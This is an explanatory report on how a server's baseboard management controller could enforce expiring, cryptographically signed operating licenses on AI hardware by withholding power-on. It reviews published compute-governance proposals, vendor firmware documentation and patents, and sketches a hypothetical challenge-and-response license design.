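# Server power-on and reset control as a way to enforce licenses on AI hardware

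## What would it mean for a server to need a license to run?

A baseboard management controller, or BMC, is a small computer inside a server that manages the rest of the machine. It can turn the server on and off, restart it, read its temperature sensors and update its firmware, the low-level software stored on a device's own chips. It works whether or not the server itself is running, so a technician can restart a crashed server remotely. Because the BMC controls whether the server starts, it is one place where a license check could be added. Some AI policy researchers want governments, or the parties to a treaty, to be able to withhold such a license from AI hardware whose owner breaks the rules.

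### The server and the computer inside it

In a common layout for AI servers, one or two general-purpose processors (CPUs) share a chassis with memory, drives, network cards and a separate board of eight graphics processing units (GPUs), which do nearly all of the AI arithmetic. Engineers also call the GPUs accelerators or AI chips. The processors, memory and operating system make up the host, the main part of the server as distinct from the BMC. The host uses a lot of power. *Power Throttling of High Performance Computing (HPC) Platform Components* (2023), a patent application from the server maker Dell, puts newer accelerator cards at 600 watts or more, so eight of them draw at least 4.8 kilowatts, not counting the CPUs and fans.

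The BMC is tiny by comparison. Supermicro, another server maker, builds the BMC in its recent platforms on the ASPEED AST2600, a chip with two ARM Cortex-A7 cores, a design used in cheap smartphones in the early 2010s. It still has everything it needs to run without the host. *License Information Based on Baseboard Management Controller* (Cisneros, Nordin and Preimesberger, 2019), a patent application from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, describes a BMC that can run on auxiliary power and has its own network port, so an administrator can reach it even when the server is off or has no operating system installed. Engineers usually call this auxiliary supply standby power, and it is on whenever the server is plugged in. The application adds that customers often keep the BMC on an internal network or leave it unconnected, which matters for any scheme that has to deliver a license to it.

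An AI server may contain more than one of these controllers. The Dell inventors note that a tray of accelerators can carry its own BMC, which typically has no link to the system BMC that manages the whole server. "BMC" on its own normally refers to the system BMC.

### What kind of license

An operating license is a signed digital permission for named hardware to run for a limited time or a limited amount of use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) uses the term in its proposal to attach a tamper-resistant supervising processor to AI chips. Because licenses expire, whoever signs them (the license authority) never has to send a shutdown command and can instead decline to sign the next one. If the hardware needs a current license for any use, the license authority has a remote off-switch.

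Hardware requests its next license in a regular exchange called a check-in. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an international "pause button" on AI development, allows check-ins over a network or through people carrying physical media. The license file can be very small. In James Petrie's design for AI chips, from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), it needs only the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the chip's identity, and a license number that lets the chip reject a license it has used before. A license for a whole server would identify the server instead, and might more naturally set its limit in days than in clock cycles.

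An operating license is different from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship a product to a particular buyer or country. The machine does not need the export license to run once it has been delivered. People confuse the two partly because one motive for operating licenses is to enforce export controls, since an authority could refuse to renew the licenses of smuggled hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility of deactivating chips that a location check places in an export-controlled country.

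Software licenses and paid feature keys are a closer comparison, and BMCs already check them. Supermicro's *OOB Key Activation Guide* covers keys that unlock paid BMC functions; each key works on one motherboard and never expires. According to Huawei's *Importing a KAE License File*, an administrator has to load a license into the BMC before the operating system can identify the server's KAE accelerators, which speed up jobs such as encryption and are not GPUs. Temporary versions of that license last 30 or 60 days. Huawei therefore already sells servers whose BMC makes some hardware unusable without a valid license. The rest of the server still works without that license, whereas an operating license covers the whole machine. The authority may also refuse an operating license to someone who has paid for everything.

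### Signatures, attestation and the root of trust

A digital signature is a number computed from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A server can therefore check a license without a network connection or the authority's secret key. If the owner edits the expiry date, the license fails the check.

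An attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. A license authority would want one from a server's BMC before issuing a license, since otherwise it might send licenses to a BMC whose owner had already removed the license check.

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the hardware that produces it, because a corrupted device can sign a false statement. Some piece of hardware has to check the firmware before it runs, and nothing else checks that hardware. Engineers call it the root of trust, and every other security check in the device depends on it working correctly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which summarizes an analysis by the research institute RAND, the root of trust in Nvidia's H100 GPU rests on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, and the GPU verifies the signature on its firmware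 when it boots. BMC chips can also hold such keys. In one version of the Hewlett Packard Enterprise design, the factory writes a key pair into fuses on the BMC chip and then disables any further change.

### The proposal

The BMC would store the license authority's public key and a current operating license for its own server. When someone pressed the power button or sent a remote power-on command, the BMC would check the license's signature, server identity and expiry date before it turned on main power or let the processors start. If any check failed, the host would not start, but the BMC would still be running on standby power and could keep requesting a new license. A stricter version would repeat the check while the server was running and slow it or shut it down once the license had expired.

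The BMC is attractive mainly because it is already there. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) describes it as a fixture of most servers, and a large AI data center would be very hard to run without remote power control. The BMC starts before the host does, so it could block startup before any of the owner's ordinary software had loaded. It is also in the power path. In Nvidia's MGX server specification, which the chip company Axiado quotes, the BMC enables the main power supply to the board that carries the CPUs and GPUs.

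Then there is time. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that AI chips with built-in checks would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without them at the frontier of AI development, counting from the day the manufacturer starts work. BMC firmware can change on machines already in the rack. (So can GPU firmware, though Petrie and Aarne expect that to need substantial help from the chip designers, whose signatures the chips demand.)

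Cloudflare's engineers used OpenBMC, an open-source firmware package, to adapt the BMCs in existing servers to new GPUs, mainly by reading the GPUs' temperature and retuning the fans. They valued being able to do this without waiting for the manufacturer. Their work suggests that a license check could be added to deployed servers in the same way. But an owner who can rewrite the fan control can also delete the check, unless something else in the server prevents it.

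A license gate of this kind has to pass three tests:

1. It stops unlicensed servers. A server without a valid license does no useful AI work, and that has to include a server that was already running when its license ran out.
2. It spares licensed ones. Dead batteries, network failures and mistakes at the license authority should rarely stop an operator who has done everything right.
3. It resists the owner, who has the machine, the tools, plenty of time and, usually, the BMC's administrator password.

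The tests are easier to apply to a concrete case, such as a cluster of 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each, or 16,384 GPUs in all. That is large, but well short of the more than 100,000 H100s that O'Gara and colleagues give as an example of what frontier developers use. At this size, faults that are rare on any one server happen often across the cluster. If the gate wrongly stopped each server once every 2,048 days, or about five and a half years, the cluster would lose one server a day on average. Since a training run can spread one computation across the whole cluster, a single stopped server can hold up all the others.

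The number of servers also affects how much work it takes to cheat. A bypass that takes a technician one hour per server would take roughly one person's working year for all 2,048 servers, a small effort for a determined company. If an administrator can send the bypass over the management network, the job might take an afternoon.

### How much has anyone published?

Almost nothing has been published on this exact idea. Ansari reviewed the literature on hardware-level AI governance from 2022 to 2026 and sorted its proposals into 20 mechanisms. They include off-switches in the chip, remote disablement and expiring licenses, but not control of server power through the BMC. A short search of the web, preprints and patents, which left out news and forums, also found no AI-governance design that makes BMC power control the point of enforcement. A company or agency may have an unpublished design.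 There is no public prototype to measure, so judging how such a gate would do on the three tests means reasoning from the behavior of its parts.

The closest policy proposals mostly put the license check in the GPU. Petrie's 2024 design checks the license in the chip's firmware, and Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU with an expired license drops to 1% of its normal performance. Even these better-studied ideas are at an early stage. Ansari rates off-switches in the chip as still requiring research and development, which means they look technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

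Petrie and Aarne's proposal comes closest to using the BMC itself. They consider hosting their supervising processor on the server's management controller or on a plug-in version of it, the Datacenter Secure Control Module. An operator can replace the module without replacing the motherboard, changing it is less likely to disrupt the GPUs' work, and it already receives information such as power use. However, they think an attacker could more easily feed it false readings because it sits off the main data path. This matters less for a bare license check, which does not need to know what the GPUs are computing. Petrie and Aarne count easy replacement as an advantage, but it is not one if the owner wants to remove the license check.

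Outside AI policy, companies have built or patented several pieces of the scheme. Lenovo's ThinkEdge servers can ship in a locked state, because they are made for sites outside data centers where thieves can reach them. A locked server interrupts its own boot and waits until an authorized person activates it through an online portal, a laptop, a phone app or, where no network is available, by exchanging information over the telephone. In the portal method described in Lenovo's *Activate or unlock the system*, the customer connects the BMC's network port to the internet and approves the server online, and the server unlocks and powers on by itself within 15 minutes. This is close to a remote authority giving a server permission to start, but the authority is the server's owner, and the purpose is to keep thieves away from the owner's data. The lock also stops the boot process partway through,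 whereas a BMC power gate would keep the host from getting power.

A patent application from Dell's inventors describes license enforcement for GPUs. A license manager sends a license over the network to the BMC on the GPU tray, or to the system BMC, which validates it and passes it on. The tray's BMC then enforces the license by switching GPU features on or off, such as particular clock speeds or the number of active cores. A customer can also cap a license at, for example, two hours a day. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists 30 September 2025 as the grant date of the companion patent, which covers accelerator license management itself. A patent doesn't prove that anyone has built the system. The intended business is renting out accelerators and charging for the features each job needs, so the BMC enforces the terms of the company that owns the hardware, and the design doesn't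 have to guard against the owner trying to break in.

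## What does the management controller control when a server powers on?

In most servers, the BMC signals another chip to turn on the main supply voltages, and other parts determine when the processors may start. The BMC can therefore keep a server off by never sending that signal, unless something else on the board can send it, such as the power button on some servers.

### Standby power and the request to start

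The BMC boots as soon as the server has standby power. On Nvidia's DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, the power button light flashes once a second while the BMC is up and the host is off. According to the *DGX B300 User Guide* (Nvidia, 2025), the server boots only if at least three of its twelve power supplies work. With fewer, only the BMC is available, and a failed license check would leave the server in much the same state.

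An administrator can start a server over the network by sending a command to the BMC through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, or IPMI, an older standard for the same job. The command takes effect only when the BMC's firmware acts on it, so the firmware can also reject or delay it. OpenBMC's power-control code already delays some commands by enforcing a minimum off time of 15 seconds from a cold start and 25 seconds after a power-off. Checking the signature on a small license file would take a tiny fraction of that time.

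A server can also start by itself after a power cut. *OpenBMC Server Power Recovery* (Geissler, 2021) describes four settings for this: leave the server alone (the default), always turn it on, always keep it off, or restore its previous state. The BMC applies the setting only if the main power is off when the BMC boots, and skips it if someone has just reset the BMC through the pinhole on the front panel. The BMC could refuse to turn the server on in this case too. If the operator of the example cluster had chosen "always on", 2,048 BMCs would check their licenses at nearly the same moment after a site-wide outage.

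The power button is harder to gate because, on some Intel-based servers, a person standing at the machine can use it to start the server without going through the BMC's firmware. The BMC chip in these servers has a pass-through circuit that connects the button directly to the rest of the board. The documentation for Verdun's code change, *SioPowerGoodAssert check at boot for HPE Proliant*, explains that the firmware takes over the line when a user sends a power command but leaves the hardware in control most of the time, so that a failed BMC is less likely to make the whole server unusable. OpenBMC's *Powering On* describes a different design, in which the button, the Redfish command and a command-line tool all set the same software property on the BMC, so one check at that point would cover all three.

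BMC firmware could keep the pass-through switched off permanently, but then nobody could start the server from the front panel if the BMC crashed. Some older server boards already have part of this drawback because they route the reset button through the BMC, which ignores presses in a secure mode.

OpenBMC's *phosphor-power-sequencer* also describes start conditions for machines with several chassis, which are planned but not yet supported. The BMC would power on only chassis that are present, enabled, available and in good condition, and would log an error if none qualified. A valid license could be another condition, which suggests that a BMC license gate would need little code.

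### The Redfish reset action

Redfish handles starting, stopping and restarting through a single action called reset. The administrator's software sends the BMC a request with a value that specifies the kind of reset. DMTF, the industry body that maintains Redfish, defines twelve values in *Resource*. The table lists the main ones and their effects in Geissler's design for OpenBMC, *OpenBMC State Management and External Interfaces* (2020).

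| Redfish value | Meaning | Effect on main power |
|---|---|---|
| On | Start the server | Turns on if it was off |
| GracefulShutdown | Let the operating system close down safely, then power off | Turns off |
| ForceOff | Turn off immediately | Turns off |
| GracefulRestart | Let the operating system close down safely, then restart | Stays on |
| ForceRestart | Restart immediately, with no warning to the host | Stays on |
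| PowerCycle | Remove power and restore it | Turns off, then on |

The other values include one that simulates a press of the power button and one that triggers a diagnostic interrupt, which typically halts the system. Manufacturers can leave values out. Lenovo's *POST*, a reference page for its server controllers, lists eight values, but not the simulated button press.

GracefulShutdown works only if the operating system acts on the request. An owner who controls the operating system can configure it to ignore the request, so a gate that has to stop a running server needs ForceOff as a fallback, even though ForceOff loses any unsaved data.

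A boot gate is a license check that happens only when the server powers on or resets. If its designers attach it only to the main power signal, it will miss both kinds of restart, because the power stays on. It will also miss restarts from inside the host. Nvidia's guide lists the Linux reboot command as one way to restart a B300, and that command does not have to go through the BMC. OpenBMC's *X86 power control* detects such restarts from a signal that changes when the host resets, by which time the restart is under way. To block them, the gate would have to act on the reset line, or the BMC would have to cut the power as soon as it detected the restart.

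### Turning on the voltages

A server board runs on many separate supply voltages, called rails. Chips can malfunction or be damaged if their rails turn on in the wrong order, so a small logic chip called a sequencer controls the order.

The BMC controls whether the power-on sequence begins, and the sequencer controls the rest. In OpenBMC's version, the BMC starts the sequence by changing the level of one signal line to the sequencer. The sequencer turns on the power rails and, once they are all on, sends back a power-good signal, which the BMC reads every three seconds. If a rail fails, the sequencer never sends power-good and the boot stops, regardless of the BMC's signal.

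Some sequencers would give the BMC more control over the rails. OpenBMC supports one such chip, the UCD90320, which accepts commands from an outside controller to configure and control the rails (Texas Instruments, 2016). On a board that connects the BMC to that command interface, the BMC could perhaps hold back only the processors' rail. A license gate has little need to be so selective, since a server with no main power can't do AI work.

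Many boards do the sequencing in a complex programmable logic device (CPLD), a chip whose circuit the manufacturer can define after making it. The 2017 draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a CPLD keeps its program until someone reprograms it in the field, and that corrupting the program can leave the machine unable to start. The BMC can often rewrite this program, which weakens the case for putting a license gate in the CPLD instead of in BMC firmware, even though the CPLD is simpler and does not run an operating system. Open Compute Project's *2S Server Tioga Pass*, the specification for a Facebook server, has a section on updating the CPLD from the BMC. On a server like that, whoever controls the BMC firmware can probably replace the CPLD's program too, unless the CPLD checks a signature first.

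The BMC's control here has two other limits. OpenBMC's *power_sequencer* notes that some rails may come on without the sequencer, so a board can be partly live even when the BMC has withheld its signal. The sequencer also responds the same way to a voltage on its wire whether the BMC or a technician's jumper put it there.

Pausing the power-up sequence is not unusual, though. HPE's ProLiant servers, which Verdun's change deals with, pause it while they load the host's firmware image into memory, so that the host cannot start too early. A license check could use the same pause.

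### Releasing the processor

A processor does nothing while its reset line is active, even if its power is stable. *Securing the Boot Process*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the usual boot sequence. The BMC or the chipset (a companion chip to the CPU, which Intel calls the platform controller hub) sets up the hardware and then releases the CPU from reset. The CPU loads its boot firmware from a flash memory chip. The firmware then loads a small program called a bootloader, which loads the operating system.

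Where a license gate can act depends on whether the BMC or the chipset releases the CPU from reset. If the BMC does, the gate can act on either the power signal or the reset line, but if the chipset does, the BMC may have no control after the power request.

Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust* describes how a small security processor inside an AMD chip verifies the first block of boot firmware before it releases the main cores. The BMC cannot skip this check or perform it for the security processor. A BMC license gate would come before this check, and the server would boot only if both passed.

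Once the CPU is running, the BMC mostly monitors the server, although it may intervene if the boot goes wrong. On some older server boards, the BMC starts a five-second timer at power-on and resets the server if the boot firmware does not stop it. After a second failure, the BMC disables the processor that failed to start and tries another. This is some precedent for a BMC disabling a single processor, although the purpose was to get the server running.

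By convention, BMC firmware should leave the host alone while the operating system is running. Geissler (2017), in *Power Restore Policy*, called this rule number one of BMC firmware: "don't mess with the host if it's up and running." Geissler was discussing a BMC that reboots while the host is working, which should only find out what state the host is in and update its records.

A runtime gate, which repeats the license check while the server runs, would have to break that rule deliberately. It would also have to deal with the host's independence from the BMC, which the rule protects. The host keeps running when the BMC reboots, and normally when the BMC hangs. According to NIST's draft, a BMC is not always strictly necessary to a server's basic computing function. An owner who crashed the BMC after startup would have a working server and no runtime gate, unless some other part, such as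 a timer in the CPLD, cut the power when the BMC stopped responding.

### What the BMC can do to the GPUs

The GPUs normally get main power along with the rest of the server. The board then releases the reset signal on PCI Express (PCIe), the link between the CPUs and the GPUs. Each GPU loads its own firmware and waits for the host to find it and load a driver. Without a running host, a powered GPU receives no work. Keeping the host off therefore idles all eight GPUs for as long as they stay in that server.

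On Nvidia's eight-GPU boards, a separate management controller, the HMC, manages the GPUs. The system BMC in the B300 can reach the GPU board, unlike the BMC in most of the trays the Dell inventors described. To read one GPU's power limit, an administrator sends the BMC a Redfish request whose address specifies the board and then the GPU.

Power limits are the clearest control the BMC has over a running GPU. In the B300, the limit can come from the GPU's firmware, a tool on the host, or a management channel that bypasses the host. A unit inside the GPU applies the strictest of the three. This helps enforcement because someone with full control of the operating system cannot raise a limit the BMC has set, although someone with the BMC's administrator password can.

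In Nvidia's example output, the GPU accepts power limits from 200 to 1,000 watts and starts at 700. When the administrator caps the whole server at 6 kilowatts, the GPU's limit drops to 562 watts. Eight GPUs at that limit would draw about 4.5 kilowatts, leaving 1.5 for everything else. Even the lowest limit, 200 watts, is about three times the 64 watts the GPU was drawing, presumably at idle. A GPU can still do useful work at 200 watts, so a power cap can slow down an unlicensed server but not stop it.

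Control of a single GPU is less well documented, and public documents don't establish whether a system BMC can hold one GPU in reset while the rest of the server runs. Redfish has standard labels for components, including "Enabled" and "Disabled", but a BMC may use them only to report a component's condition, so a label doesn't prove that the hardware can switch the component off. The five power actions in the B300's BMC menu (power on, power off, power cycle, hard reset and orderly shutdown) apply to the system. BMCs can also change the host's boot firmware settings, and on many servers one of those settings disables a PCIe slot. The boot firmware makes that change at the next restart, so the BMC only requests it. Nvidia has a specification for managing its eight-GPU Hopper boards from outside the host, but Nvidia's *Collateral References* lists it only by a document number in the company's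 NVOnline portal.

Cutting power to a GPU on an ordinary plug-in card would require a power switch on its cable as well as one at the slot, because a PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts and a 600-watt accelerator draws nearly all of its power through the cable. The BMC usually has a data connection to the slot as well. Cloudflare's engineers found in their server's schematics a slow management bus running from the BMC through a switch to the PCIe slot, and they could read the GPU's inventory data over it. Such a connection helps a license gate identify which GPUs are present, but it does not by itself let the BMC turn them off.

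The BMC is good at stopping a whole server but much weaker at stopping part of one. BMC enforcement is therefore acceptable for an operating license that covers the whole machine, but it would be a poor fit for a rule that allowed, say, only four of the eight GPUs.

### Hardware that already holds the processor in reset

Some servers already refuse to start until their firmware passes a cryptographic check. An attacker who alters the firmware can take over a machine below the level of the operating system, or make it permanently unusable. NIST's final *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018) recommends that manufacturers protect firmware against unauthorized changes, detect any that occur and recover from them. According to the 2017 draft, a small controller in PCs is typically the first device on the main board to run code, and may hold the processor in reset until it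 is ready.

Intel offers a version for servers called Platform Firmware Resilience (PFR). A programmable logic chip verifies the server's firmware images before any of that firmware runs and restores corrupt images from a protected copy. It also monitors the board's internal buses and filters out malicious traffic. According to Intel's release notes, the chip keeps the platform in reset by withholding the signal indicating that the chipset's power is good. The notes describe this as a fix for a problem with restarts that leave the power on, so a chip in this position can probably catch restarts that a gate on the main power signal would miss.

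Google's Titan chip follows a similar sequence. According to *Securing the Boot Process*, Titan holds the machine in reset while it tests its own memory, verifies its own firmware and verifies the host's boot firmware. It then signals that the rest of the machine may start. Microsoft's Cerberus, whose specifications Microsoft has published, sits between the processor and the flash chip that stores the boot firmware. Microsoft says Cerberus intercepts the host's accesses to that flash so it can measure them continuously. Microsoft lists malicious insiders with administrative privileges or access to the hardware among the threats Cerberus addresses, and an owner trying to evade a license would have both.

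To make one of these chips enforce a license, its designers would change the condition for release from "the firmware signature is valid" to "the firmware signature and the operating license are both valid". The chip already verifies signatures, and it may already have an identity that the license could name. Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* gives every chip a unique cryptographic identity, and Google gives each Titan its own keys at manufacture. The remaining changes are more substantial than they appear.

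A license expires, whereas a firmware signature stays valid unless someone revokes the key. The chip would therefore need a trustworthy clock or counter, somewhere to store the current license and a way to receive the next one. The BMC is well placed to deliver licenses because it has the network connection, but it would have to start before the host. Existing hardware allows this. Pigweed's *Complete the AST1060 SPI-monitor handoff from the RoT*, a code change for a root-of-trust chip, gives the BMC and the host separate reset lines. The chip could release the BMC, wait for it to deliver a license and then release the host. *OCP OSF Tektagon Community Edition*, an open-source firmware package for the same chip, also lists releasing the BMC to boot among its features.

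A server also couldn't recover from a missing license the way it recovers from corrupt firmware. PFR repairs corrupt firmware automatically from a stored good copy, but only the license authority can sign a new license. Intel sells PFR partly as a defense against attacks that disable servers for days or weeks. Adding a license condition to the same chip would let anyone who controlled the licenses, or could interfere with their delivery, cause that kind of outage.

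Intel's Boot Guard, a related feature, is a precedent for a startup check that overrides the owner. The manufacturer burns a public key into one-time fuses, and the processor then accepts only boot firmware signed with the matching private key. Nobody can switch the feature off afterwards, and the board will not boot if the owner installs other firmware. *Securing the Boot Process* objects that people who own hardware have a right to own its firmware. This objection would apply more strongly to an operating license, since an owner without one could not use the machine even with the manufacturer's own firmware installed.

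### Three kinds of server

How much of this a government could use depends partly on who writes the BMC firmware.

Companies such as Lenovo, HPE and Cisco sell finished servers with their own BMC firmware. In Cisco's getting-started guide for an eight-GPU server, the administrator signs in to the BMC and checks its power control early in the setup. Nvidia's B300 is also a finished server with the manufacturer's own BMC firmware, and it rejects firmware images that lack a valid signature. The manufacturer of such a server could add a license gate in a signed update. The owner would find it hard to substitute firmware without the gate, but could still decline to install the update. Nvidia also puts the B300's BMC on a replaceable module of the kind Petrie and Aarne considered.

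The largest cloud companies design their own servers and often write or adapt the BMC firmware. Meta, for example, adapts OpenBMC. Lai, in *meta-facebook*, turned on one build option so that Meta's servers would still apply the power-restore setting on every BMC boot, after the main project had changed it to take effect only when the BMC itself had lost power. As with Cloudflare's fan control, the same access would be enough to delete a license check. These companies have some of the best hardware for enforcing licenses, including Titan, Cerberus and a Microsoft control module whose BMC, called Hydra, has a built-in root of trust that Microsoft says restricts access to the firmware. But the company being licensed designs that hardware and presumably holds the keys, so a license gate there would need a key that the company does not control.

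Rack-scale systems divide power and reset control among many controllers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 combines 72 GPUs into one machine. It has 18 compute trays of four GPUs each and separate trays for the NVLink switches that connect the GPUs. Lenovo's *Management options* lists a BMC for the compute tray, another for the switch tray and a power management controller for the power shelf that feeds the rack. The contents list of Nvidia's *DGX GB200 User Guide* includes power control for a compute tray and separate resets for its HMC and BMC.

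The compute tray is the closest equivalent of a server and the natural unit for a license. The example cluster's 16,384 GPUs would fill 4,096 compute trays, so there would be twice as many BMCs to license as with eight-GPU servers. Nvidia says the switch tray's BMC manages most of that tray's peripherals. If this BMC kept the switches off, each compute tray would lose its fast connection to the others, but its own four GPUs could still run. That would hurt large training runs far more than small jobs. Cutting power at the shelf would stop everything the shelf feeds, licensed or not, so it suits a license for the whole rack.

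### What the BMC can stop by itself

The table assumes that the BMC is running firmware with a license gate and that nobody has tampered with the board.

| Event | Can the BMC stop it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on command over the network | Yes | The command goes through BMC firmware |
| Automatic start after an outage | Yes, where the BMC applies the restore setting | It can leave the main power off |
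| Press of the power button | Depends on the server | A pass-through circuit may bypass the firmware |
| Main voltages turning on | Mostly | It can withhold the signal to the sequencer, but some rails may start without it |
| Processor leaving reset | Depends on the server | The chipset or a root-of-trust chip may control the reset line |
| Restart from the operating system | Usually not in advance | The BMC detects the restart and can then cut the power |
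| Server that is already running | Yes, with ForceOff | An orderly shutdown needs the operating system's cooperation |
| Host that keeps running after the BMC has crashed | No | The host does not need the BMC to keep computing |
| One GPU in a running server | Not established | Public manuals show power caps, with a floor of 200 watts in Nvidia's example |
| GPUs that the owner has moved to another server | No | The gate belongs to the original server |

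## How would the license check work, step by step?

The BMC would request a license, the license authority would sign one, and the BMC would check the signature before turning on main power. The most detailed published design of this kind is for AI chips, but most of it would also work on a BMC.

### Petrie's design for AI chips

Under offline licensing, an AI chip stops or slows down unless it gets a fresh license, which can reach it without a network connection. Two reports from January 2024 proposed this, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND. Later that year, James Petrie worked out the details in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, aiming for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

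The regulator signs each license with a secret key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, where the manufacturer's own signature protects it from changes. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last a little under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz. The chip handles a license as follows:

1. It starts up, verifies its firmware and looks in its permanent memory for a license.
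2. It checks that the license has the right chip identity, a genuine signature, a sensible allowance and a license number higher than any it has used before.
3. If the license passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message requesting more and does no computing.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

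These licenses have no expiry date, so an owner could save up unused ones and keep running chips for some time after the regulator stopped signing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licenses before they issue more. A chip that loses power forfeits the rest of its current license.

The design needs three hardware features. Firmware verification stops the owner from loading firmware that lacks the license check. Rollback protection stops the owner from going back to an older version that the manufacturer signed before the check existed. Secure non-volatile memory holds the chip's identity and the record of used licenses. It keeps its contents without power, and the owner can't rewrite it. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions firmware authentication and rollback protection, and Petrie infers from this that the H100 has all three features.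 The amount of free secure memory is less clear, but Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits for recording licenses.

For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie describes a request-and-reply version. The chip generates a request containing random data, the owner forwards it to the regulator, and the regulator signs it and sends it back. The random data changes each time, so an old reply won't work and the chip doesn't need a list of used licenses.

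Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six.

### What has followed

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) moved the check from firmware into thousands of small circuits spread across the chip. In the main design, each circuit now generates a 128-bit random number for every license and accepts only a license signed for that number. Each circuit's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Petrie also recommends licenses that last for days, so that an owner whose connection fails has time to restore it or bring in licenses by satellite link or on a storage device.

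Other proposals attach conditions to renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds an expiry date to the license and suggests that a chip might have to report its activity or location to get its next license. According to the paper, firmware licenses on current chips are very unlikely to hold up against a state, although security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), chips periodically submit records of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time.

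All of these schemes work by withholding permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block a stop command. The owner could also block a stop command sent to a BMC by unplugging its network cable.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier mechanisms, including firmware licensing, for being all-or-nothing, and they simulate ways to slow a chip by varying amounts.

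### Moving the check to the BMC

The BMC design described here is hypothetical. It combines Petrie's request-and-reply version with things that BMCs can already do.

The BMC would first need a device key, so its chip would generate a key pair at the factory and keep the secret half. The manufacturer would record the public half in a registry next to the server's serial number. O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating keys on the device for the secure areas of AI chips, because whoever makes a key elsewhere and copies it in must be trusted to delete the original.

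At each check-in, the BMC would generate a 128-bit random number, called the challenge. It would send the challenge to the license authority with the server's identity and an attestation of its firmware, all signed with the device key. The authority would use the registry to confirm that the request came from that server and that the BMC was running firmware with the gate in it. If it approved of the owner, it would sign a license with these fields:

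| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Server identity | Prevents the owner from using one license on many servers |
| Challenge | Ties the license to a single request |
| Term | Sets how long the server may run, such as 30 days |
| License number | Lets the BMC reject an older license |
| GPU identities (optional) | Ties the license to particular GPUs |
| Signature | Shows that the authority issued the license and nobody has changed it |

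The BMC would check the signature with the authority's public key and compare the identity and challenge in the license with its own. If everything matched, it would store the license and delete the challenge, so that nobody could use the same file to start a second term.

The authority's public key could go in the BMC's signed firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design. Petrie later proposed wiring it permanently into the chip, which prevents tampering but makes the key impossible to replace. A BMC already in service can't be rewired, so its key would have to go in firmware or in unused fuses. A firmware update can replace a stolen key or a broken signature algorithm, but whoever signs the BMC firmware could also replace the key.

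The license number helps the BMC detect an old license after the server loses standby power. When the power comes back, the BMC has to reload its license from flash memory, and the owner could have copied an old license there. The BMC can reject the old copy if it stores the highest number it has accepted in a counter that cannot go down. O'Gara and colleagues suggest building such a counter by burning one fuse for each license. Weekly licenses would use about 260 fuses in five years, and daily licenses about 1,800.

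In the last step, when someone asks the server to start, the BMC would check that its license has time left and, if so, send the sequencer the usual signal to turn on the power. In OpenBMC, the check could go in the power-control service. *Cnuas* (2026), a software emulation of an AI rack, runs this service on an emulated AST2600. Redfish and IPMI requests change the signal lines that control a separate virtual server, which sends back a power-good signal. A developer could probably build and test a first version of the check on such an emulator.

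### What current BMC chips can do

The AST2600 supports firmware verification. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* describes a chain of checks that starts in the chip's unchangeable memory and continues through the bootloader to the Linux kernel. The server maker has to enable verification, and OpenBMC's *Security Working Group meeting* gives IBM's Power10 BMC as an example of a system with it enabled.

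The AST2600 document also describes a feature that lets the owner take control of the firmware from the manufacturer. The same feature allows a publicly known development key, so a valid firmware signature would prove very little on a server with the feature turned on. The document's solution is to use a separate security chip, the TPM, to record which key approved the firmware. A license authority would need to see that record before issuing a license.

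Rollback protection is also available on some servers. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* lists rollback prevention as part of the company's root of trust. The Open Compute Project's secure boot design requires components to have a way to revoke firmware that their makers once signed.

Secure memory for the license counter is the least certain of the three features. The number of free fuses probably varies between server models, because manufacturers also use fuses for keys and settings. A server with no free fuses could do without the counter by requesting a new license every time standby power came back.

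Newer chips are better suited to this job. According to the *AST2700 Enablement Guide*, the successor to the AST2600 includes Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, and can produce a chain of certificates that establishes its identity. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* lists attestation and rollback protection among the features the project's firmware must support. Axiado's server-control chip combines Caliptra with one-time-programmable memory, which would store the counter, and a hardware random number generator, which would produce the challenge.

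A root of trust can also derive a device's keys partly from the firmware it loads. *Mjolnir* (2026) explains that modified firmware then gets different keys, so it couldn't sign a request that the authority would accept. This doesn't stop an owner who has removed the license check, because that owner no longer needs licenses, but the authority would stop receiving valid requests from the server and could ask why.

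### Where the time would come from

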